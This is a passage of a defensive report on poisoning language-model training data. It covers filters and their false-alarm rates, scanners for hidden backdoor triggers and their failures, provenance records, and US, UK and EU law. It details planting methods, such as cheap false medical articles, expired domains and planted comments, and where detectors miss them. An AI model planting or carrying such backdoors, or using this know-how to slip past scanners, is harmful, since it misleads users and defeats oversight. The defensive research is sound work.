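Blocklists are the simplest filter. They suit the Pravda network, because researchers track its domains and its sites contain nothing original that a lab would need. They don't help with a planted comment on a respectable site, or with an expired domain that still has its former owner's good reputation. A lab can also favour sources with human moderators, as *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle in Health Systems* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends for medical models. Moderation isn't complete protection, because a Wikipedia snapshot can preserve an edit that moderators remove soon afterwards.

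Deduplication works against volume. If 150 sites carry the same article, it can remove 149 copies, but it keeps one.

Quality classifiers remove far more pages, though mostly for reasons unrelated to poisoning, as Graf and colleagues found with planted comments. *Winter Soldier* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. A standard NVIDIA quality classifier gave low ratings to every text the researchers had created that taught a model a harmless secret response. The researchers hadn't tried to make the texts inconspicuous, so this is close to a best case for filtering. A classifier that gives low ratings to much legitimate text would also catch many planted pages without recognising anything suspicious about them.

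A filter can also look for a subject rather than for poor writing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes one that removes material related to biological threats. It first keeps any document with no more than two words from a list of prohibited terms, which accounts for 91.58% of the pretraining documents. A small language model then examines the rest. Running it took an estimated 0.83% of the computing power used to train the main model. The study wasn't about poisoning, but a lab could use the same design to find pages on a few sensitive subjects and check only those carefully.

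Even finding all the documents on a subject is hard. *DETER* (2026) used a classifier to find medical documents in a pretraining corpus. At the setting that best balanced missed documents against false alarms, filtering would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus. Telling false medical pages from true ones is presumably much harder than recognising that a page is medical.

Anomaly detectors learn what ordinary text looks like and flag whatever differs from it. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three detectors on poisoned examples meant for post-training, and asked a language model to judge the quality of each example. The researchers ran the detectors on the questions alone, the answers alone and both together. Most set-ups found no poisoned examples, because the examples looked like normal questions and answers about the subject.

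### A fact-checking screen for medical answers

A filter needs some knowledge of the subject to catch a well-written false statement. Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University tested this kind of filter in medicine and measured how much harm false text does. Nature Medicine published their paper, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, in January 2025.

According to TechSpot, the researchers chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile, the dataset they used, contained more than 14 million references to these 60 topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write false medical articles and made versions of the Pile in which these replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one field. Models trained on the altered versions repeated more falsehoods about the targeted topics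 and gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the false articles didn't cover.

The researchers then reduced the amount of false text, in one test replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. Harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to a passage quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. The 2,000 false articles cost $5 to generate. TechSpot reports that, at the same poisoning rate, over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. That figure is a total, and a model trained on clean text also makes mistakes, so the 4.8% rise is a better measure of the poisoning's effect.

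The medical study is important evidence about planted facts because its false articles contained no trigger. Neither instruction tuning (a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests) nor changes to the prompt repaired the model. At the same poison rate, Graf and colleagues found that little remained of planted opinions after post-training. The results may differ because of the subject, the kind of post-training, or how the two teams measured success.

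Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. That is 20 times as many articles for a corpus 20 times as large, so the estimate is based on the assumption that an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the corpus. If false facts behave like the simple backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, far fewer articles would be enough, but nobody has tested this.

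The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the researchers tried. Goh and colleagues note that early medical benchmarks such as MedQA use exam-style questions that test recall. Few of these are likely to touch on any particular planted falsehood. Goh and colleagues recommend tests that involve working through a complicated case, such as OpenAI's HealthBench, and expect a poisoned model's faulty reasoning to show up there. This is plausible, since the harm in the medical study spread beyond the planted topics, but it is a prediction rather than a test result.

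Alber and colleagues built a screen that did better than the benchmarks. It picks out the medical terms in a model's answer and checks the answer's claims about them against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts, such as which drug treats which disease. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, the screen works with any model and runs almost in real time on consumer hardware.

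The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, report an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines this figure with the share of flagged content that really is harmful. The second share, or precision, must then be

$$\frac{0.857 \times 0.919}{2 \times 0.919 - 0.857} \approx 0.80.$$

(Artsi and colleagues give 81.3%, which doesn't quite fit their other two figures.) So about one warning in five was a false alarm. If harmful answers are rarer in a real hospital than in the test, false alarms will make up a larger share of the warnings.

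The screen checks a model's answers, so it can protect patients from a poisoned model without finding the poisoned training data. A lab could try the same check on web pages before training, but that would probably be harder because honest pages often state false claims in order to correct them. The screen also depends on having a trusted database for the subject. Medicine has several, though TechSpot notes that even the medical literature contains outdated treatments. The screen could not have checked a ranking of hot-dog-eating technology journalists, because no trusted database covers that subject.

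### Why an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms

Planted pages are so rare that even a very good filter flags far more honest pages than planted ones. Suppose a lab has collected a billion pages, of which 250 are planted. Its filter catches 99% of the planted pages (99% recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The table gives the results in round numbers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
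| 250 planted pages | 248 | 2 |
| 999,999,750 other pages | 1,000,000 | 998,999,750 |

The chance that a flagged page is really planted is

$$\frac{248}{248 + 1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.025\%,$$

or about one in 4,000. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The filter hasn't malfunctioned. There are 4 million honest pages for every planted one, so a small error rate among the honest pages produces an enormous number of errors.

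How much this matters depends on what the lab does with the flagged pages. Throwing them all away removes nearly all the poison and only a thousandth of the data, which is well worth doing. But an employee who spent a minute on each flagged page would need more than eight years of full-time work to find the 248. The lab also can't use the filter to accuse anyone, because nearly every accusation would be false.

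Throwing pages away does more harm when the false alarms are concentrated on one subject. A filter for false medical claims would mostly flag medical pages. If the billion pages include 20 million about medicine and all the false alarms fall there, the lab loses 5% of its medical text, perhaps including the pages that discuss and correct common myths.

Combining filters helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose the lab discards only the pages that two filters both flag, and each filter is as good as the one above. If their errors are unrelated, they both flag about 245 planted pages and only 1,000 honest ones, so one in five discarded pages is planted. In practice, two filters trained on similar data would probably make many of the same mistakes.

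No filter in the studies above has reached this hypothetical accuracy on planted web pages. None of the studies measured error rates on a commercial lab's own training data.

### Searching a finished model for an unknown backdoor

After training, a lab can test one model instead of checking a billion pages, but it doesn't know which of countless possible inputs might trigger a backdoor.

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), that relies on models memorising unusual training examples. The scanner gives a model the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets the model continue the text. Poisoned models often reproduce examples from the data used to poison them, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 such outputs with different settings and looks for recurring strings.

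The scanner then tests each recurring string for three effects that triggers tend to have. The model processes a trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt, and the model's output becomes more predictable and differs sharply from what it would otherwise write. Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. It doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

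The scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed phrase, so it missed 12%. It also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a good start, but 13 models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true rate were 20%, the chance of seeing none would still be

$$0.8^{13} \approx 5.5\%.$$

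Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists other limits. The scanner needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's servers. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences. Microsoft also offers malware scanning for prominent models in Foundry, its service for businesses that build on AI. This scanning looks for malicious code in a model's files, so it wouldn't find a behaviour the model had learned.

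Poisoning data is harder to extract from some backdoored models. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of memorisation. Their method instead trains a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. If the two models still differ on a prompt, that prompt may be close to the trigger.

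The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts this way for eight backdoored models. They scored the top ten groups on a scale where 1 means the groups most closely related to the backdoor are all at the top, in the right order. The main version of the method scored between 0.30 and 0.80, far above the average of about 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. The method produces a list for a person to review and doesn't decide whether there is a backdoor, so it has no simple rate of missed backdoors or false alarms.

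A larger test, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. It used about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and assumed that the defender has the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that use optimisation to search for a trigger never found the planted one. They found other strings that made the model misbehave, but similar strings have the same effect on unpoisoned models.

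Trying candidate triggers one by one found the real one wherever the backdoor worked. But the researchers had added the real trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens, so the experiment shows that a trigger stands out once tested, not that a defender would think to test it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They do suggest a useful warning sign: some poisoned models became easy to talk into bad behaviour in general.

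Triggers can also be facts or situations instead of fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify such triggers, assuming the defender already knows what the backdoor does. They succeeded with simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

Microsoft, Haselhorst and colleagues, and Hughes and colleagues studied backdoors added by fine-tuning or otherwise training a finished model, often with a high share of poisoned examples. Most of the models in *ToxScreen* had a poison rate of 10%. A backdoor from a few hundred web pages might leave fainter traces in a model also trained on trillions of tokens of other text.

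Planted opinions and false facts are a different problem because they have no trigger to find. *BackFlush* (2026) criticises several existing detectors for assuming narrow, explicit triggers and says these detectors don't carry over to misinformation. A lab that worries about a particular subject can ask the model about it directly, as NewsGuard and others do with known falsehoods.

### Whether a trigger can be impossible to recover

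In cryptography, someone with a secret key can produce signatures that nobody else can forge, even after seeing many examples. If a backdoor could work the same way, a defender might see it fire repeatedly and still be unable to identify its trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker can't create such a backdoor by poisoning data if the rule for the trigger enters training only through the labels of the examples.

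Let $V(x)$ be 1 if an input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker gives the training program $m$ examples that show which inputs should produce the bad behaviour, and the model learns the rule from them. A defender with another $m$ correctly labelled examples can run the same training and see whether the resulting model misbehaves on a new input. This gives the defender a test, $h(x)$, with an error rate of

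$$\Pr[h(x) \neq V(x)] \leq \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1).$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fails, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the share of ordinary inputs on which it fires. A reliable backdoor therefore gives the defender an equally reliable test. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn from examples, the poisoned model can't learn it either. Kaneko's experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this result.

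However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. Kaneko expects these to come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after an incident. The proof is therefore much more useful to a lab that has seen a backdoor set off and wants to know what else triggers it than to a lab that has seen nothing wrong.

### Tracing an answer to its training documents

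When someone notices a suspicious answer, they next need to find where the model learned it. *OLMoTrace* (2025) introduces a tool that does part of this for models from the Allen Institute for AI, including one with 32 billion parameters. The tool highlights passages in an answer that appear word for word in the model's training data and shows the source documents. It searches trillions of tokens from every training stage while the user waits.

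OLMoTrace is possible because the institute publishes its training data. For a commercial model, only the lab could run such a tool. A match shows that a passage is in the data, but not that it caused the answer, since the same sentence may appear in a thousand documents. A model can also repeat a planted claim in different words, which an exact search won't match.

Short answers are even harder to trace by matching words. *DebugLM* (2026) tested whether a standard keyword search could identify which of several datasets an answer came from. On one set of test questions, the search was right 0% of the time. DebugLM instead labels training examples with their source, so that the model learns to identify the source along with the answer. Knowing the dataset would narrow the search considerably, but someone would still have to find the planted document inside it.

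The texts in *Winter Soldier*, by contrast, were meant to help data owners find out whether someone else's model had trained on their data. If the model gives the secret response, it probably has. Planting a behaviour can therefore provide evidence about a model's training data when its developer discloses little.

### Removing what the model has learned

Once a lab has found the documents that caused the behaviour, it can retrain the model from scratch without them. It can also train the existing model further, which takes less compute but may not remove the behaviour.

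Further training weakens some backdoors much more than others. It nearly eliminated one in the experiments by Souly and colleagues but barely weakened the strongest one in the agent study by Hu and colleagues. None of this training targeted a known trigger. A lab that knows the trigger can train the model to respond normally to it and then check whether that worked.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explores a way to remove triggers that the defender doesn't know. Any such method is hard to verify, because a lab can't directly test for a trigger it has never identified, and a model that behaves well afterward may still contain the backdoor. The best available test is to plant known backdoors in a copy of the model, apply the method and see how many survive, though an attacker's backdoor could be harder to remove than the lab's own.

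### Signed content credentials

Provenance records document where content came from, without trying to judge the content itself. The most prominent example for images is C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed record to the image, listing who created it, what edits they made and which tools they used. If someone changes the image afterwards, it no longer matches the record, and checking software reports the mismatch.

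Many organisations support the idea. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, announced that it had reached 5,000 members (*5,000 members*, 2025). The camera maker Leica sells models that sign their pictures. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026). The coalition now also has a programme for certifying products and a public list of those that pass, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*.

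Very few images on the web carry content credentials so far. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, checks images it collects from websites. Its *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%, had credentials by 1 July 2026. That was up from 0.09% in mid-May, but four of the 15 came from the IPTC's own site. Thirteen passed verification. One had changed after signing, which usually happens because a delivery service re-encodes the picture, and the certificate for another had expired.

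Credentials could have helped against split-view poisoning. Someone who buys an expired domain can replace a signed photograph but can't produce a valid signature in the original photographer's name. This protects a dataset only if the original was signed and users reject any replacement without the same signature. If 0.22% of the 5.5 billion images in Re-LAION-5B had credentials, a user who required them could keep only about 12 million images. Checking hashes gives similar protection for every listed image and doesn't depend on photographers.

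Credentials on images would not have helped against planted comments, Wikipedia edits or propaganda articles. Extending signatures to text would help only when the planter is pretending to be someone else. If Germain had signed his page about hot dogs, the signature would have correctly shown that he published it and that nobody had altered it since, even though the championship it described was made up. A Russian state broadcaster could likewise put a valid signature on its own articles.

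Knowing the real source is still useful. In the Latvian election study, chatbots often cited state-owned outlets without saying they were state-owned. A state broadcaster's signature could make its articles easier to label and expose a site that presents them as its own reporting. OpenAI had signed six of the IPTC's 15 images. Those images probably came from its image generator, so a dataset maintainer who wanted only photographs could use the signatures to exclude them.

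### Documentation, bills of materials and public logs

Most documents in a dataset have no signatures, so the dataset needs its own record of where they came from. Goh and colleagues want developers of medical models to document their data sources, how they selected the data and which quality filters they applied. They compare this to the rule that drug makers must disclose where their ingredients come from. If developers kept these records, hospitals could refuse a model whose data nobody can trace.

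Outside researchers can also reconstruct missing documentation. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers, audits widely used datasets and records their sources and licences. This kind of audit would not have revealed a false sentence in a Wikipedia snapshot, because "English Wikipedia" would accurately describe the sentence's source. A regular technical audit could have done more about expired domains, because a maintainer could look up every listed domain every few months, as Carlini and colleagues did, and remove addresses whose domains had lapsed.

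A data bill of materials is a more exact form of documentation. Software companies already keep bills of materials listing every component of a program, so they can tell which products are affected when someone finds a flaw in one component. For a model, the list would include each dataset, its version and supplier, a hash of its contents, and the filters the lab applied.

A bill of materials for training data would not have kept any of the documented attacks out of a dataset the first time, except where users checked the hashes. But if somebody later finds a planted edit in a particular Wikipedia snapshot, a lab with a good bill of materials can quickly list every model trained on that snapshot. Outsiders could do the same if labs published their bills of materials, including the dates of the Common Crawl archives they used.

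A public append-only log goes further by making such records hard to rewrite. Anyone can read it, and the operator can add entries but can't change or delete old ones without being caught. Web browsers already rely on logs like this to detect fraudulent website security certificates.

A dataset maintainer wouldn't need to publish billions of hashes to use one. The maintainer can hash every page, combine the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, and repeat this until a single hash remains. That final hash goes into the log. To prove later that a given page was in the dataset, the maintainer supplies one hash for each round of pairing. Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl had 2.14 billion pages, which would take

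$$\lceil \log_2 (2.14 \times 10^9) \rceil = 31$$

rounds. A proof would therefore contain 31 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

A log made when LAION-400M came out would have let downloaders reject replaced images. It would also have helped Carlini and colleagues look for earlier attacks on that dataset, because exact matches would have ruled out all the unchanged images at once. The log would not have helped against frontrunning, planted comments or propaganda, because it would have recorded the false text. A hold on new snapshots works better against frontrunning.

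Logs could also reduce the conflict between openness and security, because a log entry reveals almost nothing by itself, unlike a full list of training pages. Someone who finds a planted page could ask the lab whether the page was in its training data and get an answer the lab can't easily fake. But the person who planted the page could ask the same question, so a lab might prefer to answer only auditors it has vetted.

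## What law and official guidance require of each party

No law requires a lab or dataset maintainer to keep a public log of its data. The main criminal statutes in the US and UK don't mention training data, so prosecutors and injured users have to rely on general laws about hacking, fraud, publishing and defective products. The EU's AI Act has a rule that mentions data poisoning, but it covers only some AI systems and doesn't apply yet.

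| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, UK Computer Misuse Act | Anyone, including planters | In force, but unclear for false text on one's own site |
| US and UK fraud laws | Anyone, including planters | In force |
| Section 230 (US) | Protects hosts | In force |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Hosts | Fully in force since February 2024 |
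| Copyright opt-outs from text and data mining (EU) | Crawlers, dataset maintainers, labs | In force |
| AI Act, Article 15 (data poisoning) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Providers of general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Training-data disclosure law, AB 2013 (California) | Developers of generative AI | In force since 1 January 2026 |
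| New Product Liability Directive (EU) | Manufacturers, including software developers | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| Joint guidance on AI data security, UK code of practice | Nobody | Voluntary |

### People who plant content

Breaking into someone else's website to change a page is a crime in both countries. But most people who plant content don't need to break in, because they can post on sites open to anyone, register a lapsed domain or publish on their own site.

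The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits knowingly transmitting information and thereby intentionally damaging a protected computer without authorisation. Almost any computer connected to the internet is protected, and damage includes harm to the integrity of data or a program. A prosecutor could argue that a poisoned model is a damaged program, but a site owner could reply that the lab's crawler requested the page and the lab chose to train on it. Courts don't appear to have settled whether the Act covers this kind of poisoning.

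Poison Fountain's organisers have made intent easier to prove in such a case by announcing that they want to damage AI systems. Proving damage would be harder, since nobody has shown that their text changed a trained model. They might still be convicted without that proof, because the Act also punishes attempts.

A planted comment often breaks a site's terms of use, but that alone is probably not a federal crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer hadn't violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by searching a database for an improper purpose, because he was entitled to use the database. The same reasoning seems to protect someone who uses an open comment box or Wikipedia's edit button for a bad purpose, at least from a charge of unauthorised access.

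The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits poisoning somewhat better. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a program or the reliability of data on a computer, or who is reckless about doing so. A court would still have to decide whether the poisoning was unauthorised. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer. The court held that the owner of an email server consents to receiving ordinary messages, but not to messages meant to disrupt the system. A lab could similarly argue that it consents only to receiving honest pages. However, Lennon sent his emails unasked, whereas a lab's crawler fetches the pages itself. The lab's argument would be weaker still if its crawler had ignored a robots.txt rule against crawling the site.

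Fraud law doesn't depend on access to a computer. The UK's Fraud Act 2006 covers dishonest false statements made to gain money or property or to cause someone a loss, and it expressly includes statements submitted to a machine. US wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property. The alleged romance fraud in Oregon fits these definitions, but Germain's hot-dog championship doesn't, because he wasn't trying to take anything from anyone.

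Consumer law also applies to companies that publish flattering lists of the best products. Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has barred a business from passing off a review site it controls as independent. A company that openly ranks its own product first on its own website probably doesn't break this rule, even if a chatbot later presents the ranking as neutral without naming the company as its source.

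Two newer British offences could apply to false text that nobody profits from. The Online Safety Act 2023 makes it a crime to send or publish a message that the sender knows to be false, intending to cause non-trivial physical or psychological harm to people likely to see it. Planted medical advice could qualify, though a prosecutor would have to prove that the sender intended to hurt readers rather than to embarrass an AI company. The National Security Act 2023 covers false statements made for a foreign power in order to interfere in British politics, among other things. The Social Design Agency's plans fit this offence quite well, but the agency is in Moscow, so it would be hard to prosecute.

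### Hosts

In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a host as the publisher of what someone else posted. The owner of the gardening site isn't liable for a commenter's false claim about a weedkiller, even if a reader has complained about it. The protection doesn't cover text the owner wrote or helped write, and it doesn't apply to federal crimes.

The EU's Digital Services Act conditionally protects hosts from liability for what users post. A host must give people a way to report illegal content, and can lose its protection if it knows about such content and doesn't act quickly. It has no general duty to monitor what users post. These conditions rarely matter for planted text, because false statements aren't necessarily illegal. A wrong date for the last frost is legal everywhere in the EU, and so is most propaganda. A false safety claim in a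 medicine advertisement is more likely to be illegal under other laws, and a host that received a clear report of one would have to deal with it.

Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Wikipedia, must also assess and reduce risks to public health and elections, including risks from coordinated fake activity. The law doesn't mention the snapshots that labs download, but a regulator could reasonably ask whether Wikipedia's risk assessment covers them.

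Sanctions go further because they apply to particular sources, whether or not an individual article is true. In March 2022, the EU banned operators from broadcasting RT and Sputnik or helping others to do so, and it has since added other outlets. It is unclear whether a chatbot helps to broadcast RT when it summarises and links to an RT article. A court that decided it does could find many violations, given how often ISD found Russian state-attributed sources in chatbots' answers. The ban doesn't automatically cover a site that copies RT's articles under another name, as the Pravda network does.

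### Crawlers and dataset maintainers

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the copyright holder has opted out. Research organisations can mine for scientific purposes despite an opt-out. In September 2024, a Hamburg court used the research exception to reject a photographer's claim against LAION, which had copied his picture to check whether it matched its caption.

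Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting this opt-out. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's Code of Practice also promise to respect robots.txt and to collect only lawfully accessible data, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

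None of these rules requires a crawler or dataset maintainer to check that content is true, or even that it is unchanged. LAION could lawfully have published its lists without hashes. Supplying pages to a lab doesn't make Common Crawl a model provider, so Article 53 doesn't apply to it. Opt-outs may make poisoning slightly easier, because newspapers have a commercial reason to withhold their articles, while propagandists want crawlers to collect theirs.

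### The AI Act's rule on data poisoning

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter how they work. The European Commission's *Article 15* specifically mentions measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, but it requires them only "where appropriate" and doesn't define how much poisoning a system must withstand.

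Article 10 comes closer to a duty to check facts. It requires the data used to train a high-risk system to be as free of errors as possible, given the system's purpose. That would cover honest mistakes as well as deliberate falsehoods.

Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, postponed both this summer, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

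Whether a chatbot is high-risk depends on the purpose for which its provider offers it, so a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk merely because people ask it medical questions. The same model would probably be high-risk if sold to diagnose patients, but probably not if sold as a general assistant, even if it gave the same dangerous answer in both cases.

### What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models

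The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that the omnibus didn't delay the duties for general-purpose models. These duties apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 53 requires providers to publish a summary of the training content. The maximum fine for not publishing one is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before August 2025. According to AIAL, the news site Euractiv reported in August 2026 that the EU's AI Office was investigating compliance.

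The summary must name the provider's crawlers and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. This helps newspapers and other large copyright holders, for whom the EU designed the summary. It is much less useful to somebody investigating poisoning, because a small gardening site with a planted page would probably not be listed.

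The provider must also keep technical documentation that regulators can request. The EU's voluntary *Model Documentation Form* includes a field for the methods, "if any", used to detect unsuitable data sources. It gives illegal content and unlawfully processed personal data as examples but doesn't mention poisoning. A company that builds a medical assistant on the model receives a general description of how the provider processed its data, but not what the provider entered in this field.

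Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The law's drafters had only the largest developers in mind. artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces a statement in which the Code's chairs say they assumed about 5 to 15 companies would be affected. For comparison, the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Using the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about

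$$6 \times (13 \times 10^{9}) \times (260 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2 \times 10^{22}$$

operations, or one five-hundredth of the threshold. Article 55 therefore exempts many of the small developers that depend most on public datasets.

Providers above the threshold must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), one of the Code's three chapters, explains how and includes "checking training data for indications of tampering". But it lists this check among protections against insider threats, such as an employee or a model that sabotages training. A comment planted on a public website before the crawler arrives involves no insider, and the lab's copy of the page is accurate. A lab could therefore comply fully with the Code without looking for planted web text.

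The wider duty to assess and reduce systemic risks could fill this gap. The chapter lists harmful manipulation of large populations among the risks that companies must consider. A model poisoned with propaganda might create that risk, though a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish probably wouldn't.

Signing the Code is voluntary. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the American signatories, along with xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

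### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The law covers systems released since 2022 and available to Californians, including free ones. Developers must describe the datasets' sources or owners, when they collected the data, and how they cleaned or modified it. xAI sued at the end of 2025 to block the law, arguing among other things that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

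A date range and a description of how the data was cleaned could help an outsider rule out some models. For example, if a developer stopped collecting data before a false page went online, its model can't have learned the claim from that page. But a high-level summary doesn't identify individual pages. And because the law requires only disclosure, a developer that did no filtering could comply by saying so.

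### Government guidance on web-scale data

*AI Data Security* gives the most specific official advice on poisoning. The US National Security Agency (NSA) published it in May 2025 with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of the UK, Australia and New Zealand. It draws on the study by Carlini and colleagues and names both split-view and frontrunning poisoning.

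| Kind of data | What the agencies ask of whoever publishes it | What they ask of whoever trains on it |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of addresses | Publish a hash of each item, download the items again periodically, and remove or flag any that have changed | Check the hashes and discard whatever doesn't match |
| Snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia | Copy pages in random order, or freeze edits long enough to review them | Use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified |
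| General web crawls | Nothing specific | Prefer content that appears on many different sites |

The agencies also want curators to certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it. Such a certificate would mean very little for a list of five billion images. Trainers should store data in a signed, append-only database, and stop a training run if the database fails its check. They should also be able to show evidence that their filters work.

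The agencies acknowledge that nobody can yet prescribe precise filtering methods for web-scale data, and they call filtering "a best-effort endeavor". They recommend that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data not use it for now. Most universities and small companies would have to stop pretraining on Common Crawl if they followed this recommendation.

The agencies suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples so that the model forgets them, but results that Souly and colleagues published five months later suggest this may do little against simple backdoors. The agencies also say that an abrupt change in a model's performance may be a sign of an attack, but a backdoor can leave ordinary performance unchanged.

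The guidance is not binding. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. A lawyer could still cite the guidance in court as evidence of what a careful developer would do.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025) is also voluntary. It notes that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". It therefore recommends that developers record the address of each scraped page and when they collected it, so that they can later check whether a reported attack reached their data. Keeping these records takes little work compared with filtering.

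The US standards agency NIST provides common terms rather than instructions. Its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies poisoned training data as a supply-chain attack. It classifies attacks through pages that a model reads while answering as indirect prompt injection, even if the page contains only a false claim and no hidden instruction. The distinction is useful because a developer who follows advice on the training supply chain may still leave the search tool unprotected.

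### If a planted medical claim injures someone

Suppose a company that sells a herbal supplement publishes an invented study claiming that the supplement is safe to take with a common blood thinner. A user who takes the blood thinner asks a chatbot about the supplement. The chatbot repeats the claim, and the user trusts the answer and ends up in hospital with internal bleeding.

She could sue the company that planted the study. To win a fraud case in the US, she would generally have to prove that the company knew the claim was false, that she relied on it, and that it led to her injury. She could still win without having read the study, because courts in many states hold people liable for a lie that reaches the victim through somebody else if they had reason to expect it would. A company that wrote the page for chatbots to repeat would find it hard to deny that it expected this. She could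 also sue the company as the supplement's seller. But if whoever planted the study were anonymous, bankrupt or abroad, she might win and still collect nothing.

A suit against the site's host would probably fail. If the company had posted the study on somebody else's forum, Section 230 would normally protect the forum in the US. In the EU, the forum could be liable only if it knew about the illegal claim and left it up. A suit against Common Crawl or a dataset maintainer would probably fail too, because the user would have to persuade a court that the maintainer owed a duty of care to a stranger who used somebody else's product.

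In the US, the lab might first argue that Section 230 protects it because the supplement company provided the information. This defence is stronger if the chatbot quoted the page than if it wrote its own advice. Courts haven't settled how far Section 230 protects AI-generated text.

The lab could also argue that a chatbot's words aren't a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court ruled that product liability didn't cover the ideas in a book and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The injured user would therefore have a stronger claim based on the search tool's design or the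 lack of a medical safety check than on the false sentence itself.

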